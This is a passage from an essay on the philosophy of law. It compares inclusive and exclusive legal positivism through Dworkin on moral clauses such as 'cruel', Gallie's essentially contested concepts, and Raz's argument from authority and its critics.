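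Timothy Endicott's *Are there any rules?* uses the same case to defend Hart, arguing that deep controversy about how to apply social rules is compatible with the view that law is a system of rules. Earl and Gray both accepted the authority of the legislature and of earlier decisions, and each accused the other of misapplying them. A positivist can add that where officials disagree about a criterion, the law on that point is unsettled until a court settles it, as Earl's court did for New York. Hart had already recognised in 1961 that courts sometimes decide questions about the most basic criteria of validity and gain the authority to do so because others accept the answer. A drawback of this reply is that it makes both judges wrong if they believed that existing law decided Elmer's case.

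### Taking constitutional courts at their word

Inclusive positivists have the simplest account of what constitutional courts appear to do. When the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Lord's Day Act violated freedom of religion, it wrote as though the Act had been defective before the judgment. In 1803 the United States Supreme Court declared that a statute contrary to the Constitution "is not law". Lawyers argue that their clients already have a right, and they criticise unfavourable rulings as mistakes about the law. An inclusive positivist can take all this literally, while an exclusive positivist has to say that judges who interpret a moral clause for the first time are creating law, although they describe themselves as discovering it.

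Waluchow, quoted by Adams, makes the same point about the United States, where he says the guarantee of due process is widely regarded as a constitutional test of fairness. This reading also explains judicial error clearly. If the Constitution refers to what is in fact equal treatment, the judges who approved racial segregation in 1896 misjudged the law as well as morality, and the court that condemned segregated schools in 1954 corrected their error.

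Judges are not consistent in their language, however, since those who call a statute void also say that they are striking it down. Inclusive positivists take judges at their word, and Dworkin could use this method against them too. If one should believe judges who say that a moral clause makes a statute invalid, one should presumably also believe Earl, who wrote as though an unenacted maxim already bound his court in a case about wills that involved no constitutional clause. Inclusive positivists can believe him only if New York's officials already accepted such maxims as law in 1889, and Gray's dissent and the reaction of other American courts suggest that many did not.

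## What a moral word in a constitution refers to, debated since 1972

Inclusive positivists think a cruel punishment can be invalid before any court rules on it. Whether the Eighth Amendment has this effect depends partly on what "cruel" refers to. If it refers to the punishments that Americans thought cruel in 1791, a historian could apply the clause without any view about cruelty. If it refers to whatever is in fact cruel, the clause may forbid punishments that its framers approved. Dworkin defended the second reading in 1972 with an argument that positivists can also use.

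### The father who forbids unfairness

Dworkin published the essay in *The New York Review of Books* on 4 May 1972 and reprinted it in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). President Richard Nixon had promised to appoint "strict constructionists" to the Supreme Court. Dworkin thought the phrase confused fidelity to the Constitution's text with a narrow view of people's rights. He argued that lawyers made this mistake because they assumed that a vague clause covers only the cases its authors had in mind, or would have recognised if they had thought of them.

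Ronald Dworkin imagines a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he has never considered. He also accepts that he may be wrong about what is fair. If one of the children convinces him that something he thought fair is unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along, not that he has changed the instruction.

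Dworkin describes this as the difference between a concept and a conception. People share the concept of unfairness if they agree that such a moral defect exists and on many standard cases of it. They have different conceptions if they disagree about why the standard cases are unfair, and so about harder cases. The father appealed to the concept. If he had listed his wishes about controversial cases, or told the children to settle them by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have laid down a conception, and his own views would have determined what the instruction required.

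When a father appeals to the concept, each child has to develop a conception of it and may get it wrong, so the children are not free to do as they like. Dworkin's sergeant is in the same position when he must choose his most experienced men.

### What follows for "cruel"

Dworkin held that the Constitution's clauses on cruelty, equal protection and due process appeal to concepts, although their drafters could have written down a particular theory of cruelty or equality instead.

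When Dworkin wrote, the Supreme Court was about to decide whether the death penalty was cruel and unusual. Execution was a standard punishment when the Eighth Amendment was ratified in 1791. If the framers had laid down their own conception of cruelty, that fact would settle the question. If they appealed to the concept of cruelty, it shows only what they believed about cruelty, and they may have been mistaken. The judges then need a conception of their own and reasons for it. Dworkin wrote that to condemn the death penalty, they would have to state principles that put it in the same class as the thumbscrew and the rack.

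Judges who correct a mistake about which punishments are cruel are applying the same standard, so they need not claim that the meaning of "cruel" has changed since 1791. On Dworkin's view, the ban on cruel punishments is also not an unfinished rule that needed more detail, because a list of banned punishments would have been a different kind of provision.

He accepted that respect for legislatures, or for settled doctrine on which people rely, might be a good reason for judges not to follow their own conception. But he insisted that these reasons compete with fidelity to the text and do not follow from it.

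The father's words are easier to interpret than a constitution because he is one person and his children can ask him what he meant. Hundreds of legislators voted for the Eighth Amendment, and some may have wanted only to ban punishments they already knew and hated. People who use a general word to cover only familiar examples don't normally write down a theory either, so the absence of a theory is weak evidence that the legislators appealed to a concept. Originalists such as Antonin Scalia later made the historical part of this objection.

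Dworkin also mentions only standard cases of unfairness, but people can share standard cases of fairness too. Suppose the family has always treated drawing lots as the model of a fair way to divide things. A child who calls drawing lots unfair has more to explain than one who raises a new case. Likewise, if Americans in 1791 saw hanging as a model of acceptable punishment, anyone whose conception of cruelty condemns it must explain why they were wrong about a central case. They may have been, since people have been wrong about central cases before, but Dworkin's distinction doesn't explain why.

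### Gallie on concepts that people never stop disputing

The distinction assumes that people with rival theories can still be arguing about the same thing. The philosopher W. B. Gallie had given an account of how they can. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Democracy was one of his examples, and it roughly meets the conditions he set:

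1. The concept credits something with a valued achievement. To call a country democratic is usually to praise it.
2. The achievement is complex, though people value it as a whole. Voters can remove governments, citizens of any race or sex can reach office, and people take part in politics at every level.
3. People can rank these parts differently without talking nonsense.
4. The achievement is open, meaning that changing circumstances alter what counts as a success and nobody can predict how.
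5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All sides claim descent from an exemplar whose authority they accept. For democracy this is a long tradition of revolts against inequality, including the French Revolution.
7. The competition between rival uses plausibly develops the achievement better than agreement would.

Gallie added the last two conditions to exclude cases in which people use one word for several things and would stop arguing if they noticed.

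"Fair" meets most of Gallie's conditions. It is a term of praise, and Gallie found two rival descriptions of social justice, one based on rewarding merit and the other on providing a decent life for everyone who cooperates. He thought any serious morality contains both. The word lacks an obvious exemplar, unless Dworkin's shared standard cases can serve as one.

"Cruel" fits Gallie's conditions less well, because it names a fault rather than an achievement. One could answer that the real argument is about humane punishment, which people value. Cruelty is complex. A punishment may be cruel because of the pain, the humiliation, its pointlessness or the attitude of the people inflicting it, and the parties to a dispute about the death penalty understand each other's criteria well enough. The seventh condition is the doubtful one. Gallie conceded that a continuing dispute might do too much harm,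 and the state may be executing people while lawyers refine their conceptions of cruelty.

Dworkin assumed that one conception of a contested concept is better than another. Gallie thought that no general principle could establish which use of such a concept is best, and that argument could not resolve these disputes, although it could give a wavering person a good reason to change sides. This disagreement matters to inclusive positivists because, if Gallie's view is true of cruelty, it is hard to see what fact makes a disputed punishment invalid before a court rules. Gallie left readers to guess whether he thought the basic concepts of ethics are contested in his sense.

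### Words with a settled legal meaning

A word in a constitution may have a legal history that fixes its meaning. In 1856 the United States Supreme Court held that "due process of law" meant the same as "the law of the land" in Magna Carta. To decide whether a procedure satisfied due process, the judges looked first at the Constitution itself and then at the settled practice of English courts, a test that a lawyer can apply without a theory of fairness.

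Precedent can have a similar effect on a word with no history as a technical term. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has held that the death penalty is not in itself cruel and unusual. A trial judge in Texas who thinks every execution is cruel still has to apply that ruling. German case groups have the same effect on "good morals".

In *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, an article on the 2000 presidential election, Jeremy Waldron points out that a technical term may have the same spelling as an ordinary word but a different meaning, and that it seldom displaces the ordinary word. This seems true of "cruel". Lawyers who want the Supreme Court to overrule its death penalty decisions argue that execution really is cruel, and they are not misusing English. Dworkin's claim is therefore too broad if he meant that every abstract clause requires fresh moral argument in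 every case. It is more plausible where no earlier law has settled what the word covers.

### Vagueness and the missing right answer

Hart placed the uncertainty of general words at their edges, and some vagueness is of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of a driver with bald tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, so by repeating the step one can "prove" that no tyre ever goes bald. By the same reasoning, if an hour of solitary confinement is not cruel, and one more minute never makes the difference, then no length of it is cruel.

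Some philosophers reject the step about the single molecule. They think there is a sharp boundary and that people don't know where it lies, so every question about a vague law has a right answer. Others think that borderline cases have no right answer. Timothy Endicott, in *Vagueness in Law* (2000), argues that vagueness makes it indeterminate how the law applies in many cases, and that the law itself is vague, not just the words used to express it. If he is right, judges cannot always decide a case by applying the law. In those cases they have to choose, and the parties receive rights or liabilities that were not definitely theirs when the dispute began.

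Inclusive positivists can accept that moral terms have unclear cases. A ban on cruelty can invalidate ear-cropping and leave the forty-third day of solitary confinement undecided, just as a ban on careless driving clearly covers some drivers but may or may not cover others. The unclear cases give exclusive positivists no argument about the clear ones.

The death penalty is a different kind of problem, because nobody thinks a small change in degree decides whether it is cruel. According to *Marry Me a Little*, cruelty is vague in several dimensions at once, because people are unsure which properties, and within what limits, make something cruel. The article counts torturing babies for fun as a clear case and the death penalty as an unclear one. Waldron draws a similar contrast about democracy. Some people treat the United States as the model of a democracy, while others think it a poor example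 because it does too little for the worst off, so they disagree about the core of the concept as well as its margin. Whether such disagreements have right answers is a question more about morality than about language, so Hart's reservation about soft positivism applies here too.

### What a contested word is good for

The argument may be worth having even if nobody can win it. During the dispute over Florida's votes in 2000, the state's secretary of state, Katherine Harris, certified George W. Bush as the winner by 537 votes and called the rule of law the "true victor". Her critics said she had undermined it. The political theorist Judith Shklar had already dismissed the phrase as "ruling-class chatter". Waldron disagreed. He found that people who invoked the rule of law in Florida disagreed about definite questions, such as whether it requires officials to follow fixed rules or allows them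 reasoned discretion, and whether repeated litigation serves or defeats it. These questions are centuries old, and he thought arguing about them deepens everyone's understanding of the ideal.

He warned that scholars can also use the label to avoid criticism. American law reviews had applied it to bankruptcy, boycotts and motherhood. He thought anyone who uses it must show that the dispute does some good. He restated the defence nearly twenty years later in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept* (Waldron, 2021), where he denied that the label is a reason to condemn a concept.

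A ban on cruel punishment can do some good of this kind. A government that wants to defend flogging has to discuss the suffering and humiliation and whether anything justifies them, not just the low cost. But a clause can improve the argument about a punishment without determining whether the punishment is cruel, so this defence of contested words leaves open whether the statute was invalid all along.

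### Thick and thin words

Moral words also differ in how much they describe. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), used "thick" for concepts such as courage and brutality, which both describe and evaluate an action. Thin words such as "right" and "good" evaluate an action but barely describe it. "Cruel" is thick, because it implies that someone made a victim suffer. "Just" is much thinner, and "fair" is somewhere in between.

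The difference affects how much guidance judges can get from a clause. A judge applying a ban on cruelty can at least start with the prisoner's suffering. The word "justice" in Canada's Charter gave judges little to start from, which may be why they turned to the basic tenets of the legal system.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can apply a thick word without sharing its evaluation. R. M. Hare thought that one could separate the word's description from its evaluation, so a sadist could pick out cruel acts as accurately as anyone else and simply like them. John McDowell replied that the acts people call cruel may have nothing in common except what matters to people who object to cruelty. An outsider who did not understand their concern could memorise old examples but would not know how to apply the word to new cases. Williams thought an outsider has to understand the concern, perhaps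 by imagining having it, but doesn't have to share it.

The congressman who opposed the Eighth Amendment seems to be on Williams's side, since he readily called punishments he wanted to keep "cruel". He was talking about obvious cases, though. In a dispute about lethal injection, an outsider could report what various opponents of cruelty would say, but to choose between them he would need a view about which of their reasons is best.

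This makes ear-cropping a weaker example for inclusive positivists than it first appears. If anyone who understands English can recognise it as cruel without making a moral judgment, an exclusive positivist can say that the enacted words already forbid it. The two camps would then disagree only about punishments where deciding whether "cruel" applies requires moral argument.

### The same meaning and two views of validity

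Both camps can accept that the Eighth Amendment appeals to the concept of cruelty. Inclusive positivists will add that a cruel punishment is therefore already invalid. Exclusive positivists will say that the framers told judges to use their own conception of cruelty, and that the result becomes law when a court adopts it. They could describe the father in Dworkin's example in the same way. He told his children to be fair but did not decide which divisions are fair, so a child who works this out is not discovering something the father laid down. Dworkin came close to this reading in a note. He wrote that saying the clauses "delegate" power to the Supreme Court is less misleading than calling them vague, provided one remembers that the judges must justify their conception by connecting it to the standard cases.

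In another note Dworkin considers the view that the Constitution forbids Congress to pass certain laws but leaves those laws valid if Congress passes them anyway. Congress would then be like a thief who has a legal duty not to sell stolen goods but still has the power to make a valid sale. Dworkin replies that the law can punish a thief, but it can discipline Congress in a way that protects individuals only by treating Congress's wrongful acts as invalid. This is a practical argument about remedies. The words forbid the same laws on either view, so their meaning alone cannot show whether a forbidden law is void.

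Exclusive positivists can accept that understanding an enactment sometimes requires value judgments. In an English case reported in 1951, Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it along a road behind his tractor. A statute required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle under the statute, which was partly meant to protect road surfaces. The judges had to weigh that purpose against the principle that criminal laws should be clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on language argues that the sources thesis is consistent with such cases. The judges needed some evaluation to find out what Parliament had prohibited, but they did not have to ask whether towing a coop on iron wheels ought to be an offence.

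These questions are harder to keep apart when the statutory word is "cruel", because a judge who decides that a punishment is cruel has usually come close to deciding that the state ought not to inflict it. Tanzania's Court of Appeal still kept them apart when it found the death penalty cruel but upheld it. A court could hardly do the same with a thin word such as "just".

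## Raz's argument from authority, 1979–1985, and the replies

The wording of a moral clause does not settle whether a cruel statute is void before a court has ruled on it, so exclusive positivists need an argument about law in general. Joseph Raz, who had written his doctorate under Hart at Oxford, argued that legal officials everywhere claim authority over the people they govern, and that a rule cannot have authority over people if they must first settle for themselves the moral question it was meant to settle.

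In a book of essays, *The Authority of Law* (1979), Raz stated the sources thesis, which holds that all law is source-based. Law is source-based if social facts alone are enough to identify it. Part of his evidence was the way people talk about judges. They distinguish a judge's legal learning from her moral insight, and they say that judges apply the law in some cases and develop it in others. The sources thesis makes sense of both distinctions, but Dworkin could reply that people are talking carelessly. Raz's deeper reason started from the fact that people who live together disagree about what is right. He thought that law gives them public standards that bind even those who think the standards mistaken. In *Authority, Law and Morality* (1985), he developed this idea into an argument about what authority is.

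### The arbitrator

Raz models authority on an arbitrator whom two people have asked to settle a dispute. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions' *Raz and the Argument from Authority (Part Two)* (2013), two farmers own a plot of land together and want to divide it fairly, but they cannot agree about what would be fair.

The arbitrator should base her ruling on reasons that already apply to the farmers, such as the quality of the soil and the work each has put in, not on which farmer she likes better. Raz calls this the dependence thesis. It describes how authorities ought to decide, so an arbitrator who misjudges the soil does not lose her authority for that alone.

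Suppose two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a piece of land, and she awards the first farmer two-thirds of it. The second farmer should not weigh her ruling against the quality of the soil, because she has already considered the soil and he would be counting it twice. Raz's pre-emption thesis is that her ruling replaces the reasons she based it on. The farmer may disregard the ruling if she was drunk or took a bribe, or if important new evidence turns up, but not just because he would have weighed the same evidence differently. If he could, there would have been no point in asking her.

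The farmers agreed to accept the ruling, but most people never agreed to obey their government, so Raz needed a justification that does not depend on consent. According to his normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following that person's directives than by relying on your own judgment. A government that employs toxicologists may know better than most people which medicines are safe, and drivers need a common rule about which side of the road to use. Authority of this kind varies from person to person. Raz pointed out that an expert pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to the government about drugs, although the traffic laws bind him like anyone else.

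Raz called the whole account the service conception of authority, because on this view authorities serve people by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

### From authority to the sources thesis

Raz's argument against moral tests of validity runs as follows:

1. Law necessarily claims legitimate authority over the people it governs.
2. Whatever sincerely claims authority must be capable of having it, so law must be capable of having authority.
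3. A directive is capable of having authority only if people can identify it without relying on the reasons it is meant to settle.
4. If a norm's validity depended on its moral merit, people would have to rely on those reasons to find out whether it was law.
5. So moral merit cannot be a test of legal validity.

Raz held that law's claim to authority can be false, but that law must be the kind of thing that could have authority. A tyrant's decrees meet this condition even when they lack authority because they are unjust or foolish. A volcano does not, because it cannot direct anyone to do anything, even if the villagers below treat its eruptions as commands.

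The example of the farmers shows why Raz thought people must be able to identify a directive without relying on the reasons behind it. If the arbitrator tells the farmers to divide the land in a fair and equitable manner, she tells them nothing new, and they will still disagree about what is fair. If she tells them to divide it midway between the boundary fences, they can do so without deciding what is fair. Raz added that a directive must be, or at least be presented as, someone's view of how people ought to act, because otherwise nobody has weighed the reasons on their behalf. Statutes and judgments easily satisfy this condition, and Raz thought that customs reflect the view of most of a population.

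He believed that much the same conclusion follows from weaker accounts of authority. Any authority must make some difference to what people have reason to do, and an order to do whatever is fair makes no difference if they already had to be fair.

Raz compared three theories of what the law includes:

- According to the sources thesis, all law is source-based.
- According to the incorporation thesis, which Raz attributed to Hart and others, the law also includes whatever source-based law entails. If a constitution bans cruel punishment and flogging is in fact cruel, the law bans flogging.
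- According to the coherence thesis, Raz's name for Dworkin's view, the law consists of source-based law together with the principles that best justify it morally.

Raz thought the coherence thesis failed on both counts. The principles that best justify a country's law may never have occurred to anyone there, so they need not be anyone's view. People also have to identify them by doing the moral reasoning that the law was supposed to spare them.

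Raz argued against the incorporation thesis by imagining a mathematician who proves that Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, is true if and only if a certain equation has a positive solution. Fifty years later, someone else solves the equation and finds that the solution is positive. Nobody would say that the first mathematician had proved the conjecture, although it follows from his result and the solution. Similarly, people who banned cruel punishment did not by doing so form the view that flogging is wrong, even if that view follows from the ban and a moral truth.

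The comparison proves less than Raz needs, because every enactment covers things its makers never considered. A tax on dogs applies to a dog born after the vote, though no legislator had a view about that dog. Raz can answer that the tax collector only has to recognise a dog, whereas someone applying a ban on cruelty has to reason morally. But then his objection to the incorporation thesis rests on the need for moral reasoning, and it no longer matters much that nobody had a view about flogging. Philosophical Disquisitions finds a related tension. Raz accepted that judges interpret texts creatively and add to what the drafters had in mind, but the 1985 article does not explain how much of what they add was already law.

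### A statute with a cruel penalty

Suppose a constitution declares that no statute is valid if its penalties are cruel. During an epidemic, the legislature requires everyone who returns from an infected town to stay home for ten days, and prescribes a public flogging for anyone who goes out. Anna has just returned from such a town. No court has considered this statute or any similar one, and she wants to know whether she has a legal duty to stay home.

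If the sources thesis is correct, Anna can find out from the public record whether she has the duty. The legislature enacted the statute and has not repealed it, and no court has set it aside, so she does. She may still think the statute wicked and expect a court to strike it down, since Raz reads the clause as a direction to judges.

If the incorporation thesis is correct, Anna also has to decide whether flogging is cruel. That may depend on how much pain and humiliation the danger of infection can justify, which the legislators must have considered when they chose the penalty. If Anna thinks flogging is cruel and her neighbour does not, they will disagree about whether either of them has to stay at home. The statute cannot settle this, because they disagree about whether it is law.

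If Dworkin's coherence thesis is correct, Anna's task is even larger, because she needs a view about which principles best justify her country's law as a whole. She would need that view even if the constitution did not mention cruelty.

### Whether law claims authority

Raz's evidence that law claims authority came mostly from how officials speak and act. They call themselves authorities, say that they impose duties, and insist that people ought to obey even a bad law until someone lawfully changes it.

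Dworkin objected that law is not a person and so cannot claim anything. If officials make the claim, then what they claim is a question of fact, and officials differ. Oliver Wendell Holmes, for example, a United States Supreme Court justice for thirty years, thought it a confusion to read moral duties into legal ones. Raz can reply that he means what officials profess when they act as officials. A judge who tells a defendant that he had a duty to pay makes the claim in the law's name, whatever she privately believes.

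Himma has also denied that legal systems necessarily claim legitimate authority. A judge who speaks of a duty to pay may mean only a legal duty, which leaves open whether the defendant has any moral reason to pay. If officials openly disclaimed any moral right to rule and simply enforced their rules, Raz would have to say that they had no legal system, only something like an efficient gang. Philip Soper, who had helped to develop inclusive positivism in the 1970s, later proposed that officials need to claim only that they are justified in enforcing the rules, which they could consistently do without claiming that anyone has a duty to obey.

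Spector's *A Pragmatic Reconstruction of Law's Claim to Authority* (2019) defends Raz's view against three criticisms: that the facts do not confirm it, that law claims legal rather than moral authority, and that "obligation" means something different in law and in morals.

Raz's view that law claims authority is plausible for familiar legal systems, but his argument needs it to be true of every possible one. A single coherent example of a legal system whose officials candidly claim no authority would refute it. An exclusive positivist could instead make the narrower claim that the argument applies wherever officials do claim authority. That would no longer prove that moral tests of validity are impossible, but it would still deprive inclusive positivists of their best examples, since American, Canadian and German officials all claim authority in Raz's sense.

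### Whether a false claim must be a possible one

Even if legal officials always claim authority, they might be claiming something that law could not have. Raz denied this because he thought that nobody can sincerely claim authority that it makes no sense for them to have. Martin (2023), in *Raz's appeal to law's authority*, argues that Raz relied on the false principle that whatever people sincerely claim must be conceptually possible. Someone can sincerely claim that spiders are insects because they are small and have no backbone, but it does not follow that a spider could be an insect.

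Martin's objection depends on the difference between people's working idea of authority and the correct account of it. Officials who claim authority apply their own rough idea of it, and most have never heard of Raz's service conception, which is supposed to be the correct account. Their claim may show that law can meet their own standard, but not that it can meet Raz's.

Martin imagines a country that awards the title of Great Sportsperson by petition and ballot, and whose voters choose the footballer Lionel Messi. A historian then shows that great sportspeople, properly understood, must be at least five feet nine inches tall. The voters' sincere choice does not make Messi that tall. The objection that any sensible person would reject the historian's account before doubting Messi's greatness would not help Raz, because people could likewise reject his account of authority if it implied that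 a constitution they regard as authoritative cannot contain the test its judges find in it.

*Must the Law Be Capable of Possessing Authority?* (2012) had already reached the same conclusion. It grants Raz that law necessarily claims authority and that his account of authority is correct, but argues that law may still be unable to meet that account's requirements.

Raz anticipated this difficulty. He allowed that officials are sometimes confused about authority but denied that they could be systematically confused, because legal institutions are so central to people's idea of authority that the institutions' claims help to form it. Martin replies that practical skill does not bring theoretical understanding, just as a fluent speaker of German may be unable to explain its grammar. This is true but does not quite answer Raz. His argument requires only that the practice judges take part in helps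 fix what "authority" means, even if judges cannot explain the concept.

Martin has a better answer to a second way of repairing the argument, which drops the officials' claims altogether. This version holds that law is necessarily an authority and that an authority's directives are necessarily identifiable without moral reasoning, so the law's directives are too. Martin replies that someone could instead start by denying the conclusion and then reject a premise. Scientists once thought they had discovered an element called monium. An element consists only of atoms with the same number of protons, and when monium turned out not to, the right conclusion was that it had never been an element. Similarly, if some laws cannot be identified without moral reasoning, anyone who accepts Raz's account of authority should conclude that law is not necessarily an authority in his sense.

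This answer also limits how far Raz can rely on the role of officials in forming the concept of authority. In some countries, the officials who claim authority for the constitution also write as though its moral clauses were tests of validity. If their practice helps to determine what authority is, it is some evidence that authority and moral tests are compatible.

### Better judgment and the right to rule

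Many philosophers reject the service conception itself. Himma (2006), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, objects that better judgment does not by itself entitle anyone to give orders. Your neighbour may be such a good investor that you would certainly end up richer by following her instructions, but she has no right to command you, and you do not wrong her by ignoring them.

When Raz returned to the service conception in 2006, he thanked a long list of critics, including Hart, Dworkin and Coleman, and predicted that most of them would find his answers insufficient. He now required not only that following the authority lead to better results, but also that acting rightly on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. This may answer the investor example, since people have good reason to run their own finances. It does not obviously help with elections. *Legitimacy Democracy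 and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of legitimacy for democracies. People may think that a statute binds them because they had an equal say in making it, even if a panel of experts would have written a better one.

In *Requiem for a Concept*, a paper for a conference in tribute to Raz, Michael Moore attacked the idea that an order replaces the reasons behind it. *The Arbitration Conception of Authority, Law as Integrity and Normative Positivism* argues that there are strong reasons to treat legal norms as replacing other reasons only if one accepts Raz's service conception. It also argues that the model of an arbitrator, Raz's own example, explains legal authority better than that conception.

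These objections weaken the argument about validity less than one might expect, because other theories of authority give their own reasons for wanting identifiable laws. If citizens disagree about flogging and settle the matter by a vote, letting the validity of the result depend on who was right about flogging defeats the purpose of voting. But this only gives a democracy a reason not to adopt a moral test of validity, and does not show that it cannot adopt one.

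### Whether a moral clause reopens every question

Waluchow's main reply in *Inclusive Legal Positivism* was that a directive can have authority without excluding all the reasons behind it. The two farmers might agree to accept the arbitrator's ruling unless it leaves one of them destitute. If she awards two-thirds of the land to the first farmer, the second can ask whether he will be destitute but cannot ask again about the soil. Her ruling has settled most of the dispute, and few people would say she had no authority. Stephen Perry had argued similarly in 1989 that a legal decision can make judges give other reasons less weight without making them ignore those reasons.

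Anna's case fits Waluchow's reply quite well. The clause allows her to ask whether flogging is cruel, but not whether ten days is too long, whether the disease is dangerous enough, or whether she personally is likely to be infectious, because the legislature has settled those questions for her.

Raz has two answers. One is that cruelty was among the things the legislature had to consider, so the clause reopens a question the statute was meant to settle. This is certainly true for the official who has to carry out the flogging, because the penalty's cruelty is his strongest reason not to do it. It is much less clear for Anna, because whether she should stay at home depends on the risk to others and the burden on her, not on the penalty's cruelty.

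Raz can also answer that a clause settles nothing on the points it leaves people to reason out for themselves. The second farmer still has to work out what counts as destitution, and the arbitrator has given him no ruling on that. Likewise, Raz can say, the constitution contains no law about whether flogging is cruel until a court decides, and people who consider the question before then are doing moral philosophy. This reply is consistent, but it relies on the sources thesis, which the argument was supposed to establish. Waluchow can agree that nobody has settled whether flogging is cruel and still say that the statute's validity depends on the answer.

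Other moral tests are easier to reconcile with Raz's argument. Suppose a constitution declares that no statute is valid if the election of the legislature was unfair. Anna might need moral judgment to decide whether an election was fair, for example if one party had owned every newspaper. But she could decide that without reconsidering what the statute was meant to settle, which is whether someone who may be infectious should stay at home and whether an official should flog her if she does not. Raz argued only that people must be able to identify a directive without relying on the reasons it adjudicates, so his argument does not exclude this test.

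Raz's argument is therefore strongest against broad moral tests of legal validity. If a constitution recognised only statutes that were right all things considered, people would have to weigh every reason again to identify the law, and the legislature's vote would settle nothing. A rule that bans only cruelty would reopen far fewer of those reasons, and a rule about fair elections would reopen none. One narrow test of this kind would be enough to refute exclusive positivism.

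### Recognising law by other marks

Coleman answered Raz by distinguishing what makes a norm law from how people find out that it is law, a distinction he had also used to answer Dworkin's objection that moral tests create uncertainty. A patient can recognise an approved medicine by the licence number on the box without knowing any chemistry, although the number does not make the medicine safe. In the same way, Anna might rely on the official gazette, a lawyer's advice or the behaviour of the police. If these usually lead people to the right answer, they can identify the law without reasoning about cruelty, even if a norm must not be cruel to be valid law.

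This seems to satisfy Raz's requirement as he worded it, that people be able to identify a directive without relying on the reasons behind it. His defenders can reply that the marks are reliable only when somebody has made the relevant judgment. A licence number is worth trusting because a regulator has tested the medicine. The gazette shows that the legislature thought flogging acceptable, or at least voted for it. If Anna relies on that, she is following the legislature's judgment, which is a social source, and the moral test does not guide her.

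Coleman's difficulty is greatest when a mark and the moral test give different results. Suppose flogging is in fact cruel, but the gazette prints the statute and every lawyer in town calls it valid. On the inclusive view, Anna has followed something that was never law. Coleman can accept this, since people also follow statutes that turn out to have been improperly enacted, perhaps because the legislature lacked a quorum and nobody noticed. But a historian could establish the missing quorum from the records without any view about quarantine, and nobody could establish the cruelty of flogging that way. Coleman's distinction therefore explains how ordinary people cope when a legal system contains a moral test, but it does not show that a norm whose validity depends on an unsettled moral question has authority over people who disagree about that question.

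### The weakest premise and the argument today

The most important step in Raz's argument is the inference that law must be capable of having authority because it claims to have it. Raz uses this step to derive a feature that all law must have from what officials profess. Without it, the argument would show only that a legal system with a broad moral test partly fails to do what its officials claim it does. That would be a good reason to keep such tests out of a constitution, but it would not prove that a constitution containing one is impossible.

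The argument remains the most widely discussed case for exclusive positivism. Martin, who criticises it, calls it one of the most famous defences of the position, and Raz encouraged him to publish his objections. In a paper for a conference in memory of Raz, who died in 2022, Bix (2023) compares Raz's thesis that law claims moral authority with Scott Shapiro's later argument that law necessarily has moral aims. He notes that Raz himself once wrote that law "by its nature has a moral task".

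Martin leaves exclusive positivists two ways to rescue the argument. They could find evidence, independent of what officials say, that every legal system is an authority in Raz's sense, or they could show that identifying a legal directive never in fact requires moral reasoning. He thinks they can show the second only by examining the directives themselves, and moral clauses are the obvious place to start.

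## Moral clauses as directions to judges, 1979–2004

Raz's argument from authority, if it succeeds, shows that moral merit can never be a test of legal validity. But it doesn't explain what a ban on cruel punishments does if it doesn't set such a test. According to Matthew Kramer's *Moral principles and legal validity*, a reply to Raz's defenders, Raz holds that moral principles are never among the criteria that make norms valid and never among the laws that judges and administrators must apply. An exclusive positivist has to explain moral clauses without giving up either claim.

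### How a clause gives judges a directed power

Raz sketched his explanation in *The Authority of Law* with the example of a law that makes contracts valid only if they are not immoral. A lawyer can check without moral argument whether the parties agreed and used the required form. If they did, Raz thought, the contract is prima facie valid, but the statement that it is conclusively valid is neither true nor false until a court decides whether the contract is immoral. On this view, when the German bank's customer got his daughter to sign a guarantee in 1982, the law left a gap about whether she was conclusively bound.

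Judges fill such a gap by using a directed power, similar to those ministers often have. Suppose Parliament orders a minister to make regulations that keep mines safe. The statute sets no figure for how much air a shaft needs, even if engineers could work out the right one. Once the minister sets a figure, mine owners must follow it because the minister set it, even if a higher figure would have been safer. A minister who chooses a low figure to please a friend abuses the power.

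An exclusive positivist reads the Eighth Amendment in the same way. The clause is law because Congress proposed it and the states ratified it. It gives courts the power and the duty to set aside a statute that imposes a cruel punishment. Judges should decide by what is in fact cruel, just as the minister should decide by what is safe, but that standard does not become law. If a court rules that ear-cropping is cruel, the ruling is law because the court made it, and a mistaken ruling binds lower courts as much as a correct one.

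Directed powers may be very common. According to Adams, Raz came to think that law must be identifiable without any evaluative argument, moral or otherwise. Raz gave the example of a duty to raise social benefits in line with inflation. After the 1979 election, the British government introduced an index that combined prices and taxes, and Raz thought that choosing the best measure of inflation might involve moral judgment, even though the task looks like arithmetic. Adams objects that a choice can have moral consequences without being a moral question. But if Raz is right, judges use moral judgment to complete the law in many cases that involve no moral clause.

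### Foreign law and the difference between validity and applicability

Raz's reply to Alexy relied on the fact that judges can apply foreign law without adopting it. Suppose a winemaker in Lyon and a restaurant in London agree that French law will govern their contract, and their dispute comes before an English judge. English law requires her to respect their choice, so she decides under French law whether the restaurant must pay. French contract law still does not govern a later sale between two Londoners, and the French parliament can change it without consulting anyone in England. English courts generally treat its content as a question of fact, on which experts give evidence.

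A norm is valid in a legal system if it belongs to that system. It is applicable to a case if the system's law requires officials to apply it there, whether or not it is valid in the system. In the winemaker's case, English law requires the court to apply French contract law, which is not valid in England. The English statute on sales is valid in England but not applicable to the case.

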